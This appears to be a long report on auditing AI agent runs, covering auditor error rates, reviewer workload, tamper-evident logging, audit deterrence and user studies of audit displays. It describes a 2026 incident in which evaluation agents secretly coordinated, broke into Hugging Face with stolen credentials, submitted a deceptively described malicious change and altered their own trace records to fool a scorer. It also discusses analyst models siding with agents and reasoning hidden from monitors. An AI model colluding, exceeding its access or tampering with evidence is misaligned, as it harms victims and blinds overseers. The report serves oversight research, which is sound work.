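In the example, the auditor flags 6.8% of the runs. Subtracting the 5% false-positive rate leaves 1.8%. Dividing that by 0.90, the detection rate of 0.95 minus the false-positive rate of 0.05, gives the true rate of 2%. This estimate is correct even though 72% of the individual flags are wrong.

For rare faults, the estimate depends heavily on how accurately the operator knows the false-positive rate. The same 6.8% flag rate implies a fault rate of 3.1% if the true false-positive rate is 4%, but only 0.9% if it is 6%. For a fault with a base rate of 20%, the same changes in the false-positive rate move the estimate only to 20.9% or 19.1%. Hall and Thompson's conclusion is therefore safest for common faults, such as unsupported claims.

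If the flagged share rises from 6.8% to 8.6% after an agent is updated, the fault rate may have doubled from 2% to 4%, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 5% to about 6.8% because the new version writes in a way that confuses the auditor more often. Reading a few dozen flagged runs from the new version would help to tell which has happened.

### Keeping the reviewers' work manageable

*We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. It also cites a 71% burnout figure for people who work in security operations centres. That figure doesn't separate the effect of alerts from the job's other strains, and burnout among people who review agent runs may be higher or lower. The paper also notes that a reviewer of a bank's agent,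 for instance, needs to know the field well enough to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one.

Overloading reviewers can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive auditor. Suppose reviewers with 680 flags rush and wrongly dismiss a quarter of the real faults among them. They find about 142 of the 200 faults. With the higher threshold of 7, they have 307 flags, and if they take their time and dismiss only 5% of the real faults among them, they find 152.

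A second automatic check can reduce the number of flagged cases that people have to review. If another auditor keeps 90% of the 190 real cases and rejects 80% of the 490 false alarms, 171 real cases and 98 false alarms remain. Precision rises from 28% to 64%, and the review takes 67 hours instead of 170. Raising the threshold to 7 instead would leave fewer real cases and more false alarms. But the gain depends on the two auditors making different mistakes. A similar model with a similar prompt may accept the same false alarms, so money is probably better spent on giving the second auditor different evidence, such as the original web pages, than on a second check of the same text.

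The same arrangement reduces computation when the first check is light. Srikumar and Nguyen describe how Anthropic cut the extra computation for filters on its models' outputs from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a heavier one only on what the light check flagged. Faults that the light check misses never reach the second check, so the light check needs a low threshold for flagging.

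Ranking helps when reviewers may run out of time. In the invented example, the 169 highest-scoring runs contain 120 of the 200 faults, so reviewers who start at the top find most of the faults in the first 42 hours. The order should also reflect possible harm. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents more heavily where the stakes are higher, and contrast an agent that summarises meeting notes with one that checks loan applications for compliance. A moderately suspicious figure in a loan decision can be worth checking before an obvious mistake in meeting notes.

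All these methods concentrate on runs that the auditor has flagged. To find out what it misses, reviewers also have to read a random sample of unflagged runs, and Dubois and colleagues recommend including such runs in the validation set. The sample has to be fairly large. In the example, 10 of the 9,320 unflagged runs are faulty. If reviewers read 300 of them at random and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that the fault rate among unflagged runs is below 1%. That still allows for up to 93 missed faults, so the auditor's detection rate could be as low as 67%.

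Srikumar and Nguyen mention that network monitoring tools may record only one packet in a thousand. That works for measuring heavy traffic, but the same rate applied to the unflagged runs would yield only nine traces. An operator with little time could spread the reading over several months and add up the results, as long as neither the agent nor the auditor changes in the meantime.

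## When AI analysts investigate more than a thousand runs

Hall and Thompson ran their test in response to an investigation of a single large incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

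In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe how they investigated the incident and what they found. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and had about 1,300 traces to examine, many of them millions of tokens long.

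The investigators could not have read all 1,300 traces themselves. If the average trace had 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, reading one at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours, and reading them all would take 65 years of full-time work. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would not have finished two traces. So the investigators left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These analysts used about $400,000 in API credits, or roughly $300 per trace, which OpenAI provided for free.

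### What the analysts did

The investigators ran twelve sweeps. In each one, GPT-5.6 Sol read every trace in parts and looked for one kind of behaviour, such as deleting messages or trying to alert a person. It listed the relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. An analyst then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, examined some of the traces and wrote up its conclusions.

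The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had little time to use the results of three of the twelve sweeps. Between the first visit and the last, OpenAI raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The higher limit let the analysts read faster, but the same three people still had to check the results.

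The published figures therefore vary in how well they are supported. The sweep for agents that considered alerting a person returned ten cases, few enough to check, and only three to six were genuine. One table classifies the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack and lists 97 as seeking access to the scoring system or information about it, but Wijk and colleagues warn that they had no time to inspect those classifications in detail. An operator could require AI-written audit reports to state, beside every figure, how many of the underlying cases a person has checked.

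### Errors and missed findings

One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of traces. A chart with missing data can look normal, but comparing the number of runs in the chart with the number in the dataset can reveal the gap.

Broad questions worked less well than narrow ones. An early sweep for deception missed that agents had altered some of the records. The investigators found examples in follow-up work, then ran a sweep for that behaviour alone, which found 96 affected traces. This sweep also missed cases they already knew about, so they treat 96 as a minimum.

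METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues cite, had already found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Better prompts helped somewhat during the August investigation. But the investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the AI analysts' errors and written more useful, better calibrated reports.

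They also say that the investigation would have been infeasible in the time available without AI. Without the unreliable analysts, people could realistically have read only a tiny sample carefully, and they could easily have missed how the agents worked together. Having analysts find passages and people confirm them is a reasonable compromise, but the people then see mostly what the analysts selected.

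Confirming a passage also requires access to the trace. One anecdote in the published report leaves open whether an agent went through with a risky experiment. The analyst's notes were unclear on this point, and the investigators added the anecdote after leaving OpenAI's offices, where the traces were.

### Taking the agent's side

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose trace it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analyst that wrote up the case did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive.

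The investigators had a second analyst review the case. It suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the message board. It added that, as far as the agent knew, the repository's owner might have approved too. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that either analyst was lying, but the second opinion made the account even less accurate.

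The second analyst mistakenly counted approval from other agents, which had no authority to give it. A more specific question might have prevented this, such as "Who was entitled to permit this action, and where in the trace did they do so?" An auditor of the heat-pump run could make a similar mistake by accepting the 12% growth figure because the agent called it probable. The auditor could instead ask which tool output contains that figure.

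Self-preference may have added to the problem, since GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. This overlap also raises the more serious concern that an analyst could deliberately mislead the investigators. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be unwanted, and reading traces full of such cooperation might have made it more likely to do the same. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but are not confident they would have detected them.

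Repeating part of the analysis with a different company's model would offer some protection, as would giving the analysts a few traces with known faults. Neither would rule out deception, because a different model can share the same blind spots and a deceptive analyst might recognise a test.

Analysts can also refuse the work, as two models did in Hall and Thompson's test. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters caused problems until the company gave the investigators access to GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) found that refusals can be concentrated in the unsafe runs that an audit is meant to catch. In one version of its audit, the auditing model refused to continue in 15 runs, 14 of which were unsafe.

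### Tracing 100 messages back to their runs

An auditor cannot tell from the available traces alone how many others are missing. The investigators began with about 80 traces and soon received about 200 more. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much of the activity these traces covered, the investigators compared them with a copy of the message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. If an agent posted a message, its trace should contain that action.

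On their second visit, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analyst look for the run that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the analyst found the runs that had written only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the check with a larger sample and concluded that the traces covered roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for runs that had interacted with the board and supplied the resulting 1,196 traces, some of which the investigators already had.

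| Traces available | Messages checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 285 | 15 about the attack | Writers of 3 found, and of 6 after a closer search by OpenAI |
| About 285 | Around 300 about the attack | Writers of 25% found |
| About 1,300 | 100 on any subject | Exact action found for 93, and a likely writer for 6 more |

The report's text gives six messages for the last row, but its detailed breakdown lists seven, which would bring the total to 101. Either way, nearly every message came from an agent in the final set. The investigators estimate that these agents wrote well over 95% of the messages, but that the traces contain only a little over 90% of the activity because many have gaps. With a sample of 100, chance alone leaves a range of about 86% to 97% around the 93.

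The larger set changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that agents had succeeded in altering some records. They could also match messages with the runs in which agents wrote and read them, which let them reconstruct how the large group projects developed. Without the check, they might have assumed that a selection covering less than a third of the activity fairly represented the incident.

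This check is worth copying because it takes little work and depends little on the analysts' judgement. A person can open the action an analyst found and see whether it contains the message. If an analyst misses a match, as happened for at least three of the first 15 messages, the traces seem less complete than they are, which is the safer error.

Most operators have some independent record they could use to check for missing traces. For example, a search provider's bill may list every query the operator's agents sent. The operator could draw 100 queries from the bill and look for each in the stored traces. If 12 were missing, a report that no agent had searched for a certain customer's name would need a warning, because the search could be in a missing trace.

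The method can only reveal gaps in activity that appears in the second record. The agents also communicated elsewhere, although the investigators believe they sent only a small minority of the relevant messages there. A sample of 100 is also too small to rule out that one important run among more than a thousand is missing.

The investigators tested their reconstructed timeline in a similar way. The traces did not give a time for each action, so an analyst estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. The investigators hid about 139,000 of the known times, one at a time, and predicted each from those around it. The median error was 12 seconds. This test favoured stretches with many known times, and one prediction elsewhere was about nine hours off, so the investigators also asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their estimates were within a few minutes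 of those times.

### Gaps and alterations in the record

Most of the traces were missing a small amount of the agent's activity, and an unknown number ended too early. Agents had also altered the record in roughly 7% of the traces. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good alteration is designed to be hard to detect. Their best argument against large hidden changes is that they would expect to have seen some of intermediate size as well.

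The agents' written reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the test's automatic scorer, not people. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their traces and reject answers obtained by forbidden means. An agent that expects an audit to affect its score may therefore have a reason to tamper with the evidence.

*Auditable Agents* describes five properties a record needs for an auditor to reach a defensible verdict. The examples in the table are either adapted from the paper or invented.

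| Property | The auditor's question | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log registers a web search but not the page that came back |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log has the email that the agent sent, but not the earlier version that a policy check blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the agent followed the rules? | A rule requires approval, but the log has no field for approvals |
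| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent that called a service, but not the one that gave it the task |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Someone could have edited the log without leaving a sign |

Nian and colleagues treat integrity as the foundation, because an altered record can appear to have the other four properties. Yet among the existing approaches they surveyed, only two offered any protection that would reveal tampering. They distinguish four levels:

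- **None.** Anyone with access can change an entry without detection.
- **Append-only.** Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptographic link ties them together.
- **Hash-chained.** Each entry carries a short code, or hash, computed from its contents and the previous hash.
- **Signed.** A digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

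For a hash chain, we can write

*hᵢ* = *H*(*eᵢ*, *hᵢ₋₁*)

where *eᵢ* is entry *i* and *H* is a function for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes entry 3 of the heat-pump trace from a page dated 2022 to one dated 2025, *h₃* no longer matches, and neither do the hashes after it. However, someone who controls the entire log could recalculate all of them. To prevent this, the operator can regularly store the latest hash in a place that the agent and its tools cannot reach.

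Even a signed log only proves that nobody changed an entry after the system signed it. An entry that was false from the start will still have a valid signature. Operators therefore need recording software that runs outside the agent's permissions, and preferably a second record from another system, such as the search provider's bill, that an auditor can compare with the log.

### When the prospect of an audit deters an agent

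Expecting an audit can lead agents to hide evidence. In a working paper of October 2026, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden analyse whether more audits would help. According to Market Business News, infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model under three conditions: evidence of a violation must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not know in advance whether it will face an audit, and the company that sets the agent's objective must be able to make the penalty strong enough.

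A simplified calculation, which is not the paper's own model, illustrates the conditions. Suppose breaking a rule is worth *b* to the agent, the auditor checks a share *q* of runs, the evidence survives with probability *s*, and getting caught costs the agent *P*. Breaking the rule does not pay if

*qsP* > *b*

When *b* is 1 and the auditor checks 5% of runs, any penalty above 20 is enough if the evidence always survives. If the agent can hide the evidence nine times out of ten, the penalty has to exceed 200. If it can always hide the evidence, no penalty works. The expected penalty is also zero if the agent can tell that its run won't be audited.

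More frequent audits also give an agent more reason to hide evidence. Cutting *s* from 1 to 0.5 saves the agent 0.5*qP*, so doubling the share of audited runs doubles the benefit of hiding evidence. Similarly, in Gans and Holden's model, stronger inspection deters some violations but leads the remaining violators to hide theirs more thoroughly. An operator who audits more runs and finds fewer violations therefore cannot assume that agents are committing fewer.

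The model is theoretical, and real agents may not weigh costs and benefits this way. An operator who uses another company's finished model also usually cannot set the penalties. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested a threat of review on coding agents that could pass tests by breaking the specification. The threat deterred one of the models in the main study, whereas stating the rule in a single sentence stopped all of them from cheating. But a clear rule is not always enough. The instructions in the OpenAI test allowed only one method and said that others would fail, yet the agents tried hard to get around the restriction.

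One reason may be that many of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's developers estimate that the permitted method cannot work on about 30% to 40% of the target programs. Gans and Holden examine a similar case where an agent gets credit only for completing a task that has no solution. Stopping earns no credit, so an unauthorised attempt can look better if the worst it can earn is also no credit. The agent has more reason to stop if it gets credit for recognising that the task cannot be completed safely.

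If an evaluation gives one point for the right market size and none for "I found no 2025 figure", a guess never scores worse than an honest report and sometimes scores better. An audit that penalises unsupported figures helps correct this, especially if the evaluation also rewards agents for admitting that they found no evidence.

### If written reasoning becomes less informative

The investigators could establish why the agents acted as they did largely because the agents wrote openly about their reasons. Many discussed changing their records but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone with the full trace could read it. Wijk and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their written reasoning.

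That openness may not last. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites evidence that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to hide its intentions. A model could learn to hide uncertainty in the same way. If developers penalised the agent in the heat-pump run whenever an auditor found the word "probably", the agent might learn to omit the word instead of searching for a better source. It is safer to base any penalty on whether the evidence supports the claim.

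Some of the reasoning is already hard to interpret. The agents in the incident often wrote in fragments and used their own invented terms. The investigators marked several passages whose meaning they could not determine, and left one out because even a paraphrase would have suggested more certainty than they had.

In *Loss of Oversight*, an AISI report, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues draw on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit. They consider written reasoning useful evidence at present, and among the most compelling for convincing decision-makers to act. They write that watching only an agent's actions provides a baseline where harmful actions are obviously incriminating, but is not enough by itself.

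Guessing a growth rate is not an obviously incriminating action. Without the agent's written reasoning, an auditor of the heat-pump run could still find that the factor of 1.12 appears in no tool output. Losing the reasoning should therefore weaken checks of claims against evidence less than checks that depend on the agent's intentions. But the auditor could not tell whether the agent knowingly guessed or mistook 12% for an established fact. The operator would know that the figure needs a source, but not whether to change the agent's instructions about guessing or how it checks facts.

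## How people read and use audit reports

An accurate audit doesn't help if the operator misreads the report or never opens it. The eight-person review of DiscoveryAgent's paper is one of the few experiments in which people used an AI audit to find errors. Other researchers have studied how well people check an agent's run from its steps or sources, and how they respond when a language model expresses doubt. Most participants in these studies had no independent auditor's verdict, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a report should contain.

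### Checking an agent from its list of steps

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. The researchers began with the agent's existing display, which shows the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

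Participants gave the agent three tasks at once: put a pizza in an online basket, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could step in during the run and try again. The result was still wrong in 1 of 9 attempts at the pizza task, 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task. The paper gives no times or confidence ratings for this study.

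In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it, much as the agent in the heat-pump run guessed a growth rate. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. The estimate was in the record, but participants found the record wordy and repetitive. An estimated price looks the same as one the agent found, and several participants looked mainly at the final result or opened the steps only if the result seemed odd.

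Reading the steps was not always enough to catch errors either. In one pizza run, the participant believed a log that recorded three added items, although the basket had gained only two. In most of the failed recipe runs, the agent had not scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section. A list of actions omits those the agent never took, so the reader has to know what to expect and notice that it is missing.

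### When a sensible process hides a wrong answer

The researchers then tested three shorter displays, with the full trace still available beside each one:

- **Flowchart** showed the main actions as linked boxes.
- **Citation** explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots.
- **Specification** listed the requirements that the answer had to meet and the assumptions that the agent had made.

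Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the earlier study, judged whether the answers from finished runs were correct. They could also reply that there was not enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
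| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People did best with the specification, but each display had different tasks, so some tasks may have been easier. The first column shows 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the full trace more often, so the extra reading may explain part of the gain. The researchers did not report confidence ratings here.

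Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can open the right website and still read the wrong row. A flowchart of the heat-pump run would show a search, a source, a growth adjustment and a calculation, roughly the steps a human analyst might take, but it would not show that the growth adjustment was based on a guess.

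Screenshots could be just as persuasive. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because there seemed to be evidence for every requirement, and some did not open all the screenshots. But people also used the process to catch errors, so removing it altogether would not solve the problem. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. Others found the specification confusing because it was detached from the order of events.

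### What the redesigned display improved

The final display combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot.

Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original display and four with the redesigned one. Half the runs had wrong answers. Participants had a flexible limit of five minutes per task and could use the web. They rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 7.

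| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
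| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The paper does not list how many wrong answers people caught, but its averages imply 13 of 24 with either display. So the redesign helped people catch errors faster, but not catch more of them. The two additional correct judgements came from right answers that people no longer rejected.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, but this difference disappeared with the redesign. An operator who asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have lost a useful warning that an answer might be wrong.

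The paper's summary that confidence rose without a meaningful gain in accuracy fairly describes these results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measured the changes with Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. It was 0.56 for confidence, a medium effect (95% confidence interval −1.19 to 2.51), and 0.18 for accuracy (−0.52 to 0.94). Both intervals include zero, so either change could be due to chance. The increase in confidence on missed errors was larger, at 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88). Even this is weak evidence, because it is based on 11 judgements per display, and some of them must have come from the same people.

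The green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and deliberately followed the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even when the trace wrongly recorded it as met. One participant complained that the display seemed "100% confident". A real auditor should give fewer undeserved ticks, but readers may find those that remain just as convincing.

People also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 looked at calculations, for example, and some missed errors elsewhere in the process. In the heat-pump run, the calculation is the only step that is certainly correct.

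### Showing the source pages with HANSEL

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) show readers the web pages behind an answer instead of a description of the agent's steps. They first examined 96 runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps, and 42% of the pages visited, were needed to verify the answer. The rest were mostly navigation, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

HANSEL uses GPT-5.4 to select the relevant pages from a finished run. It then reopens them as live pages, restores the agent's filters and search terms, and highlights the evidence in red. In one example, the agent was asked to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. A reader could see the wrong location on the page, correct it and get new results with the other filters still in place. An ordinary link might have opened the site without those settings.

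Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of which were wrong, and had to submit the correct answer. They used HANSEL for four tasks and an ordinary chat display with source links for the other four. The full trace was available in both conditions, so the study tested adding the pages to the trace rather than replacing it. The times in the table cover only the tasks that people answered correctly.

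| | Ordinary display | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Correct answers submitted | 42 of 56 (75%) | 46 of 56 (82%) |
| Correct answers when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Correct answers when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The saving in time is well supported, and participants also reported less effort. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.29). Confidence rose by more than a point, even though people using HANSEL still failed to submit the right answer in nine of the 28 tasks where the agent was wrong. Some participants treated the pages as a starting point for their own check, while others mainly confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions and then accepted its answer.

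HANSEL found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence, and 80% of the pages it selected were ones they had marked. The missed pages matter more than the irrelevant ones because they can hide the problem, while irrelevant pages only waste a little of the reader's time.

For the heat-pump run, HANSEL could show the trade page with "2021" and "€8.0 billion" highlighted, and an attentive reader would notice the wrong year. But the 12% growth rate did not come from any page, so HANSEL would have nothing to highlight, and an audit report has to state that the source is missing.

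### How readers respond to expressed doubt

A report can show readers how doubtful an answer is instead of giving them more evidence. Researchers have tested this mainly on single answers from language models, without tool calls or long traces. The results may not fully apply to agents, because their records contain more material that readers can check or be impressed by.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and the questions were either multiple-choice, from many subjects, or short trivia. People saw the model's explanation but not its internal probability. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the internal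 probabilities. The models' ordinary explanations therefore conveyed little of the uncertainty in their internal probabilities.

In a second experiment, the explanations began with wording such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They came in three lengths, from a bare statement of about nine words to a full explanation with a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People adjusted their estimates to the wording, as intended. But longer explanations also made them more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements).

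To estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses where the two happened to match. Calibration and discrimination improved, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Participants could use the wording to judge when to doubt an answer, but most lacked the knowledge to find a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

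The experiment used only words, which people can interpret very differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a 2025 paper on how language models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. *Words or Numbers?* (Bodenberger and Thommes, 2025) studied decisions that did not involve AI and recommended that managers use numbers, because verbal phrases can influence decisions in unintended ways.

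People can also interpret the same confidence percentage differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays that included "85% confident". Some thought the figure meant the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant how much of the answer was accurate, or how much of it came from the source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to.

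The same team showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a figure of 85% or 30%, source icons, source icons with worded confidence, or nothing. Percentages received the lowest trust ratings, significantly below plain labels and source icons, but the differences were small. Across the confidence displays, high confidence raised the perceived accuracy of an answer only from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale.

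Lower trust may be reasonable, since many of the answers were wrong. The researchers assigned high or low confidence to each answer regardless of whether it was right, so the experiment could not test whether an accurate percentage helps people decide. It measured people's impressions of the chatbot but not what they would have done with its answers.

The placement of uncertainty warnings may also matter. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from a language model. Their average confidence in their own answers was 4.25 out of 5 without any uncertainty display. It fell to 4.09 when the display gave one level of uncertainty for the whole answer, and to 3.96 when it gave a level for each relation stated in the answer. Marking individual tokens had no significant effect. But none of the displays significantly changed the gap in people's confidence between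 when the model was right and when it was wrong, so the warnings made people more cautious in general without clearly helping them find the bad answers.

### What to put in a report

These results suggest that a report should begin with a verdict on a particular decision, such as whether to send a figure to a client, because whether a fault matters depends on the use. In the first Microsoft study, one participant received five of the six tuna recipes, noticed that one was missing, and considered the list good enough. For someone using the list to avoid fish, the same omission could be serious. A reader given only a confidence score has to work out whether a fault matters for their purpose.

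The report should then present a few findings, putting any that could change the decision before minor ones such as a broken link or a clumsy search. Readers of Magentic-UI's full trace struggled with its length, and experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that extra text can raise confidence without improving judgement. Too many findings can also overload reviewers, as too many alerts do.

Auditors should put each disputed claim next to the evidence they checked. HANSEL's users worked faster with highlighted pages and rated the highlights' usefulness 4.79 out of 5 on average. When there is no page to reopen, the auditor can cite the exact trace entry instead. Readers may assume a claim is supported just because evidence appears beside it, so the auditor should also explain what the evidence does not establish.

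The three people who spotted the estimated aquarium price found that noticing a problem is only part of the work. So the report should include the check that would settle the doubt, such as a source to consult or a question for the client, and a safe alternative if the check fails. For the aquarium, that alternative might be a range of savings based on the lowest and highest possible child price.

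Readers also need to know what the auditor did not examine. One participant in the Microsoft studies preferred the specification because only it showed what the agent had been unable to find. In the later study, another participant said he could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly. *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (Mishra, Karthik and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an expert report on a website does not mention a requirement, the website may have met it, or the experts may not have tested it on that page. An audit report that lists only problems creates the same ambiguity.

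Finally, the report should give the auditor's own error rate, because people may defer to an auditor as readily as to an agent. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 people looked for failures in shopping chatbots, with and without help from AI. They provoked more failures with the AI's help, but often accepted its assessments and draft reports with little change. Four practitioners who reviewed the results wanted to know how much the audit had covered, whether they could reproduce its findings, and how well the auditing agents performed.

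To interpret an error rate, a reader has to know what counted as a right answer in the test. The agents that Mishra and colleagues built found 67 of the 78 accessibility problems in the test set, or 86%, but only 56% of the agents' flags matched a problem in the expert reports. That implies about 53 unmatched flags. Some of these may be real problems that the experts did not report, so the true precision could be higher than 56%.

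### A specimen report

The following report is an illustration. The run is the invented heat-pump example, and the auditor's test results are also invented.

> **ILLUSTRATIVE AUDIT OF AN INVENTED RUN**
>
> **Verdict.** The figure of €12.6 billion for 2025 should not go to the client, because the agent found no figure for that year.
>
> **Finding 1. The figure depends on a guess.** The only source is a 2022 trade page that gives €8.0 billion for 2021 (entry 3). The agent assumed growth of "probably about 12% a year" (entry 4), but no tool output contains this rate. Growth of 5% a year would give €9.7 billion, and 20% would give €16.6 billion.
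>
> **Finding 2. The link does not support the 2025 figure.** The trade page supports only the 2021 figure.
>
> **Settling the doubt.** The next step is to look for a published 2025 total that covers the same products and countries. If there is none, the 2021 figure should be used instead, with its year stated.
>
> **Not examined.** The auditor read all six trace entries but did not search the web. It did not check whether the €8.0 billion is correct or whether it includes installation.
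>
> **Auditor's error rate.** In 200 similar runs labelled by people, the auditor flagged 84 of the 100 with an unsupported main figure and 6 of the 100 without one. If one run in five has this fault, about 78% of the auditor's flags are correct, and about 4% of the runs it passes still have the fault.

The specimen gives the error rate as the share of flags that are correct and the share of passed runs that are faulty, because readers of a report need these figures. Both assume that one in five runs is faulty and would change if that rate were different.

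No published study seems to have tested this format as a whole. HANSEL comes closest to testing the display of claims beside their evidence, but it used live pages and gave no verdict. The redesigned Magentic-UI display marked requirements as unknown, but the study tested this together with several other changes. The decision-based verdict, the order of the findings, the advice on how to resolve doubts and the auditor's error rate remain untested on people reading audits of finished runs. Readers might ignore the error rate, or take a precise figure as a sign that the auditor is reliable.

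A fair test would randomly include or omit one element of the report at a time and measure whether people made the right decision. Some of the reports would have to be wrong, because otherwise a format that merely persuaded people to follow the auditor would look like a success.

### Short reports and full records

In the study of the three summaries, participants ranked the displays by preference, and eight also ranked them by how well they supported checking. The full Magentic-UI trace came last for preference (average rank 3.00) but first for checking (2.00). People seem to recognise that they need the details even though they would rather not read them.

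People are more likely to read a short report, but it leaves out much of what could reveal the auditor's mistakes, so they have to take more on trust. A full report lets them check everything, but many never will. One participant in the final Microsoft study admitted that he could "shut [his] brain off" when using such systems. Participants in these studies knew that the researchers were testing how well they checked, so people at work may read even less.

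The redesigned display linked a short summary to the full record. In the study of this display, all the participants used the text of the trace at some point, compared with half in the study of the three summaries. But they caught no more wrong answers with the redesign than with the original display, and they were more confident about the ones they missed.

An operator might reduce this false confidence by making readers do some of the work, such as opening the main source and writing down what it supports before they see the auditor's verdict. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which measures that forced people to think reduced overreliance. But people preferred less demanding systems, with which they performed worse, so readers may resist the extra step or rush through it.

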